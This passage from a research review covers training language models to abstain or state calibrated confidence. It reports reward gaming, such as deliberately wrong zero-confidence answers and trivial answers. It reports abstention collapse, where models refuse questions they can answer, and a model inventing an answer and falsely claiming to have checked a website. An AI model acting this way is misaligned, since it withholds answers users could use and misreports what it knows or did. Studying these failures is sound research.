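Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, used a simpler rule, which they call a binary retrieval-augmented reward. During training, a program retrieves web documents related to each response, and a language model checks the response against them. The response earns 0 if it contradicts the documents anywhere and 1 if it doesn't. The finished model works without the documents.

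"I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it gets the same reward as a right answer. This puts the guessing threshold at 100%, so the reward alone never favors answering. The model keeps answering because of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. As in the earlier RLHF calculation, the odds between two kinds of response change only if their rewards differ, so the best policy under this objective keeps right answers and abstentions in their original proportion and eliminates only the errors.

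Chen and colleagues trained Qwen 3 8B this way on real requests from chatbot users. They then tested it on PopQA, which asks about many little-known people and works. The model abstained on 55.2% of the questions, and its accuracy on those it answered rose from 22.3% to 40.2%.

These figures imply that right answers fell from about 20% of all questions to 18%, while errors fell from 71% to 27%. If the model had abstained on the same number of questions at random, right answers would have fallen by about 10 points instead of 2. The model hadn't lost knowledge, since it got 20.6% right when the prompt told it to guess, compared with 20.2% before training. But when it could abstain, about 60% of the answers it gave were wrong, so it was far from the 100% threshold.

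### When a model stops answering

A penalty for errors can also make a model abstain on questions it knows well. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) studies a reward of +1 for a right answer, −λ for an error and 0 for abstaining. Under this reward, a model should answer only when its chance of being right is above λ/(1 + λ), but the paper proves that gradient training can produce quite different behavior.

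Suppose λ is 4.5, so the threshold is 82%. The model has a 90% chance of being right on half the questions and a 20% chance on the other half. Answering gains an average of 0.45 points per question in the first half and loses 3.4 in the second, so the model should answer only the first half. But if it starts by answering everything, it loses an average of about 1.5 points per question, and the easiest way to stop the losses is to answer less often on all questions.

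Let P be the probability that the model answers a question and v the log-odds of answering. Training pushes v by an amount proportional to

P(1 − P) × [expected score from answering − β(v − v₀)]

where v₀ is the starting value and β is the weight of the drift penalty. The factor P(1 − P) multiplies both the reward and the pull back towards the starting model. It is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers once in a thousand attempts. By then the model rarely gets a chance to learn that some answers would pay, and the drift penalty hardly pulls it back. The average reward has meanwhile risen from −1.5 to 0, so the training curve looks like progress.

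GRPO also weakens the penalty as answers become rare. If only one of eight attempts gives an answer, that answer's advantage is 2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the penalty, λ. A penalty of 4.5 then acts like a penalty of 1, and the threshold drops from 82% to 50%.

Che and colleagues reproduced the collapse in Qwen 2.5 1.5B. On 500 questions the model could reliably answer, its median probability of answering fell from 100% to under 1% within ten training steps. When they forced it to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time. In a control run, they removed the reward signal from the difficult training questions, and the model kept answering the easy ones. This is strong evidence that losses on difficult questions caused the model to stop answering easy ones. In a single run, a 7B model collapsed just as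 fast, stayed collapsed for about 6,000 steps, and then recovered on many of the questions.

The conditions were artificial. The model had to choose between an answer token and a refusal token before writing anything else, and Che and colleagues built the training mix so that answering every question would lose points. Their proof also assumes that the model uses the same limited internal signal to make this choice for every question. They suggest that TruthRL avoided the collapse because its penalty is only 1 and because answering every question in its data may not have lost points on average.

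Zhang and colleagues' results show that a model can keep answering some questions even when answering all of them would lose points on average. Their figures imply that Qwen 2.5 7B got about 80% of PopQA questions wrong before training, so answering everything would have lost many points. After TruthRL training, it still answered 20% of the questions.

Zhang and colleagues found that they couldn't steer how often the model abstained by adjusting the reward for abstaining. With a reward of −1, it answered nearly everything. At −0.9, the share of questions it answered dropped abruptly, and further increases in the reward did little. In eight of nine combinations of model and data set, that share varied by less than 5 percentage points as the reward went from −0.5 to +0.5. They describe the answer rates as collapsing into a narrow, conservative range, though it wasn't always conservative, since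 Llama 3.1 8B answered over 90% of TriviaQA questions. Abstention varied more in Wei and colleagues' work, from 15% to 34%, but they used different data and supplied retrieved documents, and it isn't clear which difference matters.

### Two attempted repairs

Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *UCPO*, found that a fixed reward for abstaining can make a model abstain too little or too much. They gave 1 for a right answer, 0 for an error, and 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8 for an abstention. Qwen 3 8B was already strong at mathematics and hardly ever abstained on it. Llama 3.1 8B initially solved only 19% of the test problems, and at abstention rewards of 0.5 or more it ended up abstaining on every training problem. Abstaining usually had a higher expected reward for that model than answering, but the model also gave up on problems it could have solved.

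UCPO calculates the advantages of right and wrong answers without the abstentions. It then sets the advantage of abstaining to that of a right answer multiplied by

γ = [W/(U + W)] × (1 − U) − [R/(R + W)] × U

where R, W and U are the shares of right, wrong and abstaining attempts. With two right, five wrong and one abstaining, γ is 0.69 and training encourages abstention. With two right, one wrong and five abstaining, it is −0.35 and training discourages it.

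This prevented the collapse. Llama abstained on 39% of the mathematics problems, and its accuracy on those it answered rose from 19% to 28%. On general multiple-choice questions, it abstained on 47%, and its accuracy on those it answered rose from 44% to 59%. But UCPO discards any question unless the model's attempts include both a right and a wrong answer, so the model gets no direct signal from questions it never gets right, which are the ones where abstaining matters most. This may be why UCPO did badly in Zhang and colleagues' tests. After UCPO training, Qwen 3 8B answered 41% of PopQA questions and got 72% of those wrong.

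In *TIAR*, Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) kept TruthRL's reward and added 1 − 2p to the advantage of abstaining, where p is the share of right answers among the attempts that didn't abstain. If one answer in five is right, this adds 0.6, and if four in five are right, it subtracts 0.6. They present this as adapting to each question's difficulty, but TruthRL already encourages abstaining when wrong answers outnumber right ones and discourages it when they don't. The adjustment strengthens that push without moving the threshold from 50%.

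The gains were small. TIAR beat TruthRL on only 17 of the 31 parts of AbstentionBench, and that result comes from a single training run. With TIAR or UCPO, a developer who wants a model to abstain more or less often still has to retrain it.

### Comparing models at the same coverage

A developer can also let the model answer every question and then withhold the answers with low confidence, which Zhang and colleagues call selective answering. Moving the confidence cutoff changes the share of questions answered without any training. Selective answering is hard to compare fairly with abstention training because a model usually answers a different number of questions under each method.

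In their earlier example, the cautious model answers 5% of questions and the bold one answers 80%. Out of 10,000 questions, the cautious model gets 495 right and 5 wrong, while the bold one gets 7,200 right and 800 wrong. The cautious model is better only if a wrong answer does more than about 8.4 times as much harm as a right answer does good. But if at least 495 of the bold model's 500 most confident answers are right, it is at least as accurate as the cautious model when limited to those answers, and it can answer 7,500 more questions for anyone willing to accept more errors.

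Zhang and colleagues applied this test to abstention training. They measured how many questions the trained model answered, kept the same number of the most confident answers from selective answering, and compared the error rates. They also split the result into two abilities with an exact formula:

risk = [errors before − (corrected − broken) − errors withheld] / answers given

"Corrected" counts wrong answers that training made right, and "broken" counts right answers that it made wrong. Their difference measures answering ability. Distinguishing ability is the share of questions the trained model declined to answer that the starting model would have got wrong.

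Suppose the starting model gets 60 of 100 questions right. Abstention training corrects six of its wrong answers and makes two of its right answers wrong. The trained model also abstains on 30 questions, 24 of which it used to get wrong. That leaves 40 − 4 − 24 = 12 errors in 70 answers, a risk of 17.1%. If selective answering also withheld 30 answers, 24 of them wrong, it would leave 16 errors in 70 answers, or 22.9%, because it can't correct any. The whole advantage of training in this example comes from its net gain of four correct answers.

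Zhang and colleagues trained three models with TruthRL on three sets of factual questions and compared them with selective answering by the same models before training. On average, 84.3% of the questions the TruthRL models declined were ones the starting model got wrong. Selective answering reached 59.5% when it measured confidence by the probability of the answer's tokens. It reached 84.6% with semantic entropy, which samples ten more answers, groups those that mean the same and measures how scattered they are. TruthRL still had the lower risk, 26.9% compared with 31.3%, because it turned more wrong answers right than right answers wrong in all nine combinations of model and question set.

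### Training for accuracy, then withholding answers

If abstention training does better mainly because it improves the answers, a developer could train only for right answers and withhold the doubtful ones afterwards. Zhang and colleagues call this approach TAPS. It combines their GRPO training for accuracy, which penalizes abstentions as much as errors, with the refitted probe described earlier. The table gives average risk at matched coverage. The TruthRL row averages results across three rewards for abstaining.

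| Method | Risk after abstention training | Starting model with a probe | Accuracy training with a probe (TAPS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 28.98% | 24.77% | 20.86% |
| TruthRL | 27.45% | 31.37% | 25.96% |
| UCPO | 31.96% | 26.14% | 22.55% |

Risk was 1.5 to 9.4 points lower with TAPS than with abstention training. On these questions, R-Tuning and UCPO did worse than even a probe on the untrained model.

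TAPS's advantage over TruthRL is much less certain. TAPS won 17 of 27 comparisons, and the average gain came entirely from Qwen 3 8B, where its risk was 5 points lower. On the other two models, its risk was 0.3 points higher. With semantic entropy instead of a probe, the average advantage shrank to 0.2 points. TAPS seems to match TruthRL, and it lets the developer choose the coverage afterwards.

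Chen and colleagues didn't compare their method with selective answering. Their model answered 45% of PopQA questions and got about 60% of those answers wrong. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the untrained Qwen 3 8B answered 41% of questions and got 52% of those answers wrong when semantic entropy was used to decide which questions to answer. The comparison is rough because the prompts and test questions differed, but it doesn't suggest that the binary reward beats a good confidence measure.

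Without its filter, a TAPS model guesses freely, because the first stage trains it to answer everything. The risk figures don't show this drawback. Abstention training, by contrast, teaches the model itself to decline when unsure. A developer can also add a probe to a TruthRL model, and this sometimes beat TAPS at low coverage on two of the three data sets. But the probe can only withhold more answers, because the model never produces one for a question it declines.

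### Unnecessary abstentions and what users want

Over-refusal, or declining questions the model could have answered, is hard to measure for the same reason. *Rejection Improves Reliability* (2024) points out that testers can count a model's correct answers, but not the correct answers it could have given to questions it refused. Zhang and colleagues' split has the same problem, because they classify each abstention by what the model would have answered before training. Che and colleagues and Chen and colleagues partly solved this by forcing the model to answer.

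Whether the lost answers matter depends on how much users mind abstentions. Suppose a user gives a right answer +1 point and an error −1. On the CRAG questions answered from memory, the TruthRL model scores higher than the original model unless the user gives an abstention less than about −0.9. Few people would rate "I don't know" almost as low as an answer they knew was false. But Hosking and colleagues' raters, who missed many errors, penalized refusals more than factual mistakes.

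Chen and colleagues' results are mildly reassuring. On AlpacaEval, where a language model compares answers to general requests in place of human judges, their model's win rate barely changed, from 54.7% to 53.9%. Training on a more gradual factuality score lowered it to 42.2%, because the model learned to give vague or irrelevant true statements. This is indirect evidence about what people prefer, and most of these requests probably don't call for an abstention.

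### New subjects and long answers

Abstention learned through rewards carries over to new subjects fairly well. Wei and colleagues trained only on CRAG, yet on Natural Questions, Llama's error rate when answering from memory fell from 49.2% to 30.9%, while its share of correct answers stayed at 44%. On grade-school math, the TruthRL model abstained on only 2.7% of problems and solved slightly more than before.

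The R-Tuning model abstained on 91.3% of the same math problems and got 2.4% right, down from 83.0% before training. A model given ordinary SFT on the same subject got only 16.3% right. Both models had probably stopped reasoning through problems, so many of the abstentions that look like extreme over-refusal may have been justified, because the R-Tuning model could no longer solve those problems.

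Training a model to abstain for one reason carries over less easily to questions where it should abstain for a different reason. In Pan and colleagues' tests, Llama abstained on only 47% of questions with a false premise after training with either TruthRL or TIAR. Qwen 3 8B abstained on 88% to 90%, so the starting model mattered much more than the choice of method. Zhang and colleagues fitted each probe and trained each model on the same data set they tested it on, so their results don't show how well TAPS works on an unfamiliar subject.

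In long answers, a model can leave out doubtful claims instead of declining to answer. The binary reward encourages this because a response with even one false claim earns nothing. If each claim has an independent 90% chance of being true, a response with ten claims earns the reward 35% of the time and one with five claims 59% of the time. After this training, the average number of claims in Qwen 3 8B's biographies fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6.

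The same pressure can also make a model say too little. When Chen and colleagues set the drift penalty too low, the model learned to write very short, uninformative answers. Tripling the penalty prevented this. Zhang and colleagues tested TAPS only on short answers, which it either gives or withholds whole. Withholding one of these shorter biographies in the same way would discard about nine true claims to avoid five false ones.

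## Rewarding accurate statements of confidence

Abstention training builds one guessing threshold into a model, but people who ask the same question may need different ones. Someone who can check a name in seconds can use an answer with a 30% chance of being right, while someone about to act on the answer needs much better odds. Developers can instead let the model always answer and reward it for accurately stating how likely the answer is to be right, so that readers can apply their own thresholds. This reward targets miscalibration directly, but it doesn't require the model to give fewer wrong answers.

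### A reward for honest probabilities

A scoring rule gives a score to a stated probability once the outcome is known. The rule is proper if stating the true probability gives the best expected score. One example is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract it from the usual correctness reward. If z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, then

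reward = z − (q − z)²

A right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q². If the answer's true chance of being right is p, the expected reward is

p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The best report is therefore q = p, which earns p² on average. If p is 0.3, reporting 30% earns an average of 0.09, while reporting 90% earns 0.09 − 0.36 = −0.27. A reward for correctness alone would average 0.3 in both cases. The model still earns the most by giving its most probable answer, because p² rises with p. Switching to an answer with a 10% chance of being correct would cut the expected reward from 0.09 to 0.01.

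The reward needs the correctness term because without it, an honest report gets −p(1 − p), or −0.21 in this example, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence gets 0, the highest possible score. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on the Brier score alone, it learned to write empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence, which gave it perfect calibration but zero accuracy.

The balance between the two terms also matters. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) tried doubling the Brier penalty. An honest report then earns p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is below 50%, so a deliberate error earns a higher reward on those questions. They also tried the logarithmic score, which adds ln q for a right answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. With that score, a deliberate error earns a higher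 reward when p is below about 65%. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 3B on a version of HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several supplied paragraphs. The researchers had removed some of the paragraphs.

| Reward | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness and Brier | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness and doubled Brier | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
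| Correctness and logarithmic | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

With the doubled penalty, the model lost about a sixth of its right answers on easy questions and more than half on hard ones, as the formula predicts. Some of its zero-confidence answers were "Unknown", so part of the lost accuracy comes from abstention. In effect, doubling the penalty restores TruthRL's 50% threshold, except that a false answer with 0% confidence gets the same reward as "Unknown".

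### Calibration on familiar and new tasks

Damani and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen 2.5 7B with GRPO on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs of text. A third of the questions had both paragraphs needed to answer them, a third had one and a third had neither. The model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and a confidence score between 0 and 1.

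The table compares this model with one trained only for correctness. The new tasks are six other tests covering trivia, obscure facts, mathematics, common sense and graduate-level science. Ranking is the chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one, so 50% is no better than random.

| Training | HotpotQA: right | HotpotQA: calibration error | New tasks: right | New tasks: calibration error | New tasks: ranking |
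|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 53 points | 53.3% | 40 points | 54% |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 37 points | 53.9% | 46 points | 50% |
| Correctness reward, separate classifier | 63.0% | 7 points | 53.9% | 24 points | 58% |
| Correctness and Brier reward | 62.1% | 3 points | 56.2% | 21 points | 68% |

The correctness-only model got 37% of the HotpotQA questions wrong and had a calibration error of 37 points, so it must have stated nearly 100% confidence every time. It had not been trained to state its confidence, so it was an easy baseline to beat. The classifier, a second 7B model trained to predict whether the first model's answers are right, is a fairer comparison. The model trained with the new reward beat the classifier only slightly on calibration but clearly on ranking.

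Most of the improvement came from the reward, not the written analysis. Without the analysis, the error of the model trained with the Brier reward rose from 3 to 9 points on HotpotQA. When the model trained only for correctness wrote such an analysis, its error fell only from 37 to 34 points.

The average for new tasks combines large errors in opposite directions. On SimpleQA, the model got 12% of questions right with a calibration error of 34 points, which implies an average stated confidence of about 46%. On CommonsenseQA, it got 91% right with an error of 30 points, which implies an average confidence of about 61%. Accuracy differed by 79 points between the two tests, but average confidence differed by only about 15. The model had learned something about which answers to doubt, but much less about how to judge the difficulty of an unfamiliar test. It also sometimes gave contradictory answers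 to the same question with confidences that added up to more than 100%.

One SimpleQA question asks who won the Oceanography Society's Jerlov Award in 2018. The winner was Annick Bricaud. The correctness-only model answered Laurence C. Smith, with 100% confidence. The Brier-trained model answered "Dr. David W. Schiedek", with 25% confidence, and explained that this was not a well-known name in oceanography. Its analysis also stated that the society's website didn't list the winner, although the model had not looked anything up. The new reward lowered the model's confidence but didn't stop it from fabricating. Across SimpleQA, each model answered about 88% of the questions incorrectly.

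### Every threshold at once

The same reward follows from the explicit confidence targets that Kalai and colleagues proposed for tests. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, give a right answer 1 point, a wrong one −1 and an abstention 2t − 1, which puts the guessing threshold at t. The model states a confidence q. The program counts this as an answer for every threshold up to q and as an abstention for every threshold above it. Averaging over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives

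right answer: q + (q − q²) = 1 − (1 − q)²

wrong answer: −q + (q − q²) = −q²

Damani and colleagues use these rewards. Training a model to state its confidence honestly as a single number is therefore equivalent to training it for every threshold at once.

Wu and colleagues first tried the more direct method of putting a random threshold in each prompt and rewarding the model based on it. But how often the model abstained barely changed with the threshold, and it abstained too often even when the prompt allowed any guess. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) introduces a method intended to fix this, so that a model can follow a stated target without an outside rule for interpreting its confidence.

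Training a model to state its confidence worked better. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen 3 4B this way on mathematics and tested it on 100 very hard competition problems. It solved 39.5% of them, compared with 36.1% for a model trained only for correctness. Its calibration error was 18 points instead of 56, and its ranking score was 90% instead of 79%.

The model's ranking of its answers on SimpleQA also improved, from 56% to 70%, although its training had included no factual questions. Its calibration there was poor, though Wu and colleagues describe it as comparable to that of much larger models. The model got 6% of the questions right and had a calibration error of 46 points. The paper's figures imply that it gave a wrong answer with at least 50% confidence on at least 40% of the questions.

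### Training only the confidence

Another way to prevent deliberate errors is to train only the model's stated confidence, not its answers. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) has the model answer first, then treats that answer as fixed while training the confidence that follows. The method can therefore use the logarithmic score safely without a correctness term.

Rewarding Llama 3 8B for stating its confidence accurately on TriviaQA cut its calibration error from 34.6 to 2.3 points, while its accuracy stayed at 63.1%. Its confidence also ranked correct answers above wrong ones 86% of the time, up from 59%. A probe on the model's hidden states had a slightly lower calibration error, 1.9 points, but ranked answers correctly only 82% of the time. With PPO-M and PPO-C, which correct a reward model instead of checking answers, the calibration error was still more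 than 32 points.

The trained confidence also transferred better than the probe. On medical exam questions, training cut the model's calibration error from 44.8 points to 11.5 and raised its ranking score from 51% to 66%. The probe had an error of 21.0 points and a ranking score of 55%. On CommonsenseQA, training raised the model's ranking score from 54% to 64% but left its calibration error at about 29 points.

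### Confidence that stays near 90%

Results with newer and larger models are more mixed. When Damani and colleagues repeated their experiment with Qwen 3 8B, calibration error on HotpotQA was 23 points, compared with 36 for correctness-only training, a much smaller improvement than the drop from 37 to 3 with Qwen 2.5. Wang, Luo and colleagues used the same reward to train Qwen 3 8B on mathematics in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026). Calibration error fell, but ranking did not improve. Between an easier test and a harder one, the trained model's accuracy fell by 39.1%, but its average confidence fell by only 9.7%.

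*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports a clearer failure with a 14B model. Over 437 training steps on TriviaQA, average stated confidence stayed between 91% and 93%, while accuracy varied between 69% and 81%. The runs were lightly tuned, so they don't show that the method can't work at this size, but they are a reason not to assume that the 7B results will carry over to the largest models.

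Wang and colleagues explain why confidence can get stuck. Reinforcement learning can reward only what the model tries, and the three models they examined stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses. Training changes the model's preference for a confidence value c in proportion to

probability of stating c × (expected score of c − average score)

Brier rewards only weakly correct an overconfident model if it rarely states a lower confidence. Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the model states 90% confidence in 99 of 100 attempts and 30% in the other. The expected reward is −0.57 for stating 90% and −0.21 for stating 30%, so the push towards 30% is about 0.0036. If the model stated each equally often, the push would be 0.09, about 25 times as strong. Che and colleagues found the same obstacle in abstention training.

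Wang and colleagues propose CalibSFT, a round of SFT before reinforcement learning. The model attempts each question 50 times, and the target confidence for each attempt is halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the attempt's result, counted as 100% if right and 0% if wrong. If the model succeeds 30% of the time, the target is 65% for a right attempt and 15% for a wrong one, so the average target is still 30%. Training uses equal numbers of examples for each target value, and the model imitates the reasoning only from right attempts. Wang and colleagues report that this improved both calibration and ranking for five reinforcement learning methods across 16 tests, while accuracy stayed similar. SFT can thus make a model less overconfident when its targets come from the model's own record, whereas Gao's argument concerned targets that reflect what someone else knows.

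### Stated confidence and internal confidence

A model's stated confidence can differ from the confidence that its internal activity or repeated answers suggest. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) calls a close match between the two faithful calibration, and measures it for a response as

1 − average |confidence expressed − internal confidence|

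A model can be perfectly calibrated without accurately stating its confidence in each answer. Suppose its internal confidence is 90% for half its answers and 50% for the rest, and both figures are accurate. If it states 70% confidence every time, it is perfectly calibrated, because 70% of its answers are right. But each stated figure is 20 points off its internal confidence, and readers can't tell which answers are more likely to be right.

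*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) found a different kind of gap in an 8B model trained to forecast events. Events to which the model gave a 93% chance happened 70% of the time, and those to which it gave a 75% chance happened 44% of the time. A probe on its hidden states had a calibration error of 4 points, compared with 9 for the stated figures. Both scored about 76% on ranking, so the probe was no better than the stated figures at telling good forecasts from bad ones on these questions. Adjusting the stated figures to match past results would probably have removed most of the difference in calibration error.

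Training can also improve how a model uses its internal signals. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) found that calibration training on Llama 3 8B moved many wrong answers from high to low confidence, rather than lowering confidence on every answer. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that reads the model's internal estimate and steers its stated confidence to match, which reduced calibration error by a factor of four to seven.

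*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) describes methods that train or prompt a model to match its stated confidence to the agreement among its repeated answers. But a model that has learned a common misconception will repeat it consistently, so matching confidence to agreement will make it state high confidence in a wrong answer. Rewards based on correctness can at least penalize that error during training.

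### One number for many claims

Confidence is harder to define for a long answer. In the earlier example, a biography with ten claims that were each 90% likely to be true had only a 35% chance of being entirely correct. A reader who sees "35%" might reject a biography that is mostly right, one who sees "90%" might not expect an error in it, and neither would know which claim to check.

One solution is to reward a separate confidence for each answer. Bani-Harouni and colleagues tried this in a second experiment, using questions with several right answers. Calibration error fell from 53 to 8 points, and ranking rose from 60% to 69%. The method requires a way to check every answer during training.

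Wu and colleagues tried to avoid that drawback in mathematics, where they knew only whether the final answer was right. Their model stated its confidence in each step of a solution, and the reward used either the product of these confidences or the lowest one. The product allows overconfidence about individual steps. Ten steps at 80% each give 11% for the whole solution, which may be about right even if some steps are certainly wrong. Using the lowest confidence worked better because it encourages the model to identify its weakest step. The score for ranking individual steps rose from 62% to 79%, but the calibration error was still 26 points. The method also assumes that one wrong step makes the whole answer wrong. This is often true of a proof but not of a biography, where a wrong birthplace doesn't make the occupation wrong.

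*Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024) scores what readers conclude from a text instead of the confidence stated in it. It calls a model linguistically calibrated if people who read its long answers can make calibrated forecasts about related questions. Suppose a reader sees a paragraph about Belize and then gives a 60% chance that Punta Gorda is the capital of Toledo District. Training can grade that forecast with a proper scoring rule and reward the model for paragraphs that lead to forecasts that score well. A simulated reader makes the forecasts during training, so the result depends on how closely the simulated reader resembles real ones.

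### Whether readers act on it

*LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) also trains a model on how a listener responds to its answers. One model answers a question, and another, acting as the listener, accepts or rejects the answer. Preference optimization then favors answers that sound convincing when they are right and doubtful when they are wrong. The training covers tone and detail as well as explicit numbers. This matters because Zhou and colleagues found that people treat a plain statement as a confident one.

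LACIE worked on models of up to 70 billion parameters, though calibration here means agreement with the simulated listener's decisions. The trained models also abstained more often, although this wasn't the stated goal, and training on TriviaQA made them more truthful on TruthfulQA. On TriviaQA, LACIE's calibration error was 12 points and its ranking score was 72%, compared with 2.3 points and 86% for *Rewarding Doubt*. But the two papers measure confidence differently, so these results don't show which method would help people more.

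Users say they want to know how confident a chatbot is. In the survey reported in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), 81% of respondents had noticed inaccurate information from a chatbot in the past 30 days, and respondents thought that knowing its confidence would help with many kinds of task. However, *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) warns that people may trust a precise confidence figure too much even when it is well calibrated on average.

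General warnings don't seem to be enough. In an experiment with 500 people seeking health information, *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) found that descriptions of the risks lowered trust in language models but didn't make people more confident about when to rely on them. Statements of confidence that vary from answer to answer might do better because they indicate which answers to doubt, but the experiment didn't test them.

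People may also need to learn whether a model's past answers were right before they can judge its reliability. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that without such feedback, a model that had been wrong in the last four trials was as persuasive as one that had been right. In the final trials, models changed participants' minds 89% of the time when participants had started out unsure and 44% of the time when they had started out confident. This study didn't test stated confidence either, but someone who never learns which answers were right can't tell whether answers given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time.

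### When a number is more useful than "I don't know"

A confidence statement is most useful when readers differ in how much an error would harm them. For a reader who can easily check an answer, an error might do a quarter as much harm as a right answer does good, so an answer is worth using if it is at least 20% likely to be right. For a reader who can't check and would suffer from an error, the harm might be nine times the benefit, which raises the threshold to 90%. A model that gives calibrated confidence lets both readers apply their own thresholds, while a model that abstains below 50% withholds leads the first reader could use and gives the second reader answers that are too risky.

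Abstaining is more useful when even the best answer is too unlikely to be worth checking. A birthday with a 1-in-365 chance of being right doesn't help the reader, and someone may copy the date without the stated confidence. Abstaining is also safer when another program uses the answer and ignores the confidence, or when the model gives nearly every answer the same confidence.

A developer can train a model to state its confidence and then withhold answers below a cutoff. This is a form of the selective answering that Zhang and colleagues compared with abstention training at matched coverage. But a cutoff that works on one subject may fail on another. With the model that Wu and colleagues trained on mathematics, a 50% cutoff would let through wrong answers to at least 40% of SimpleQA questions. The developer therefore needs questions with known answers from each new subject to check how often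 the model is right when it states 50% confidence.
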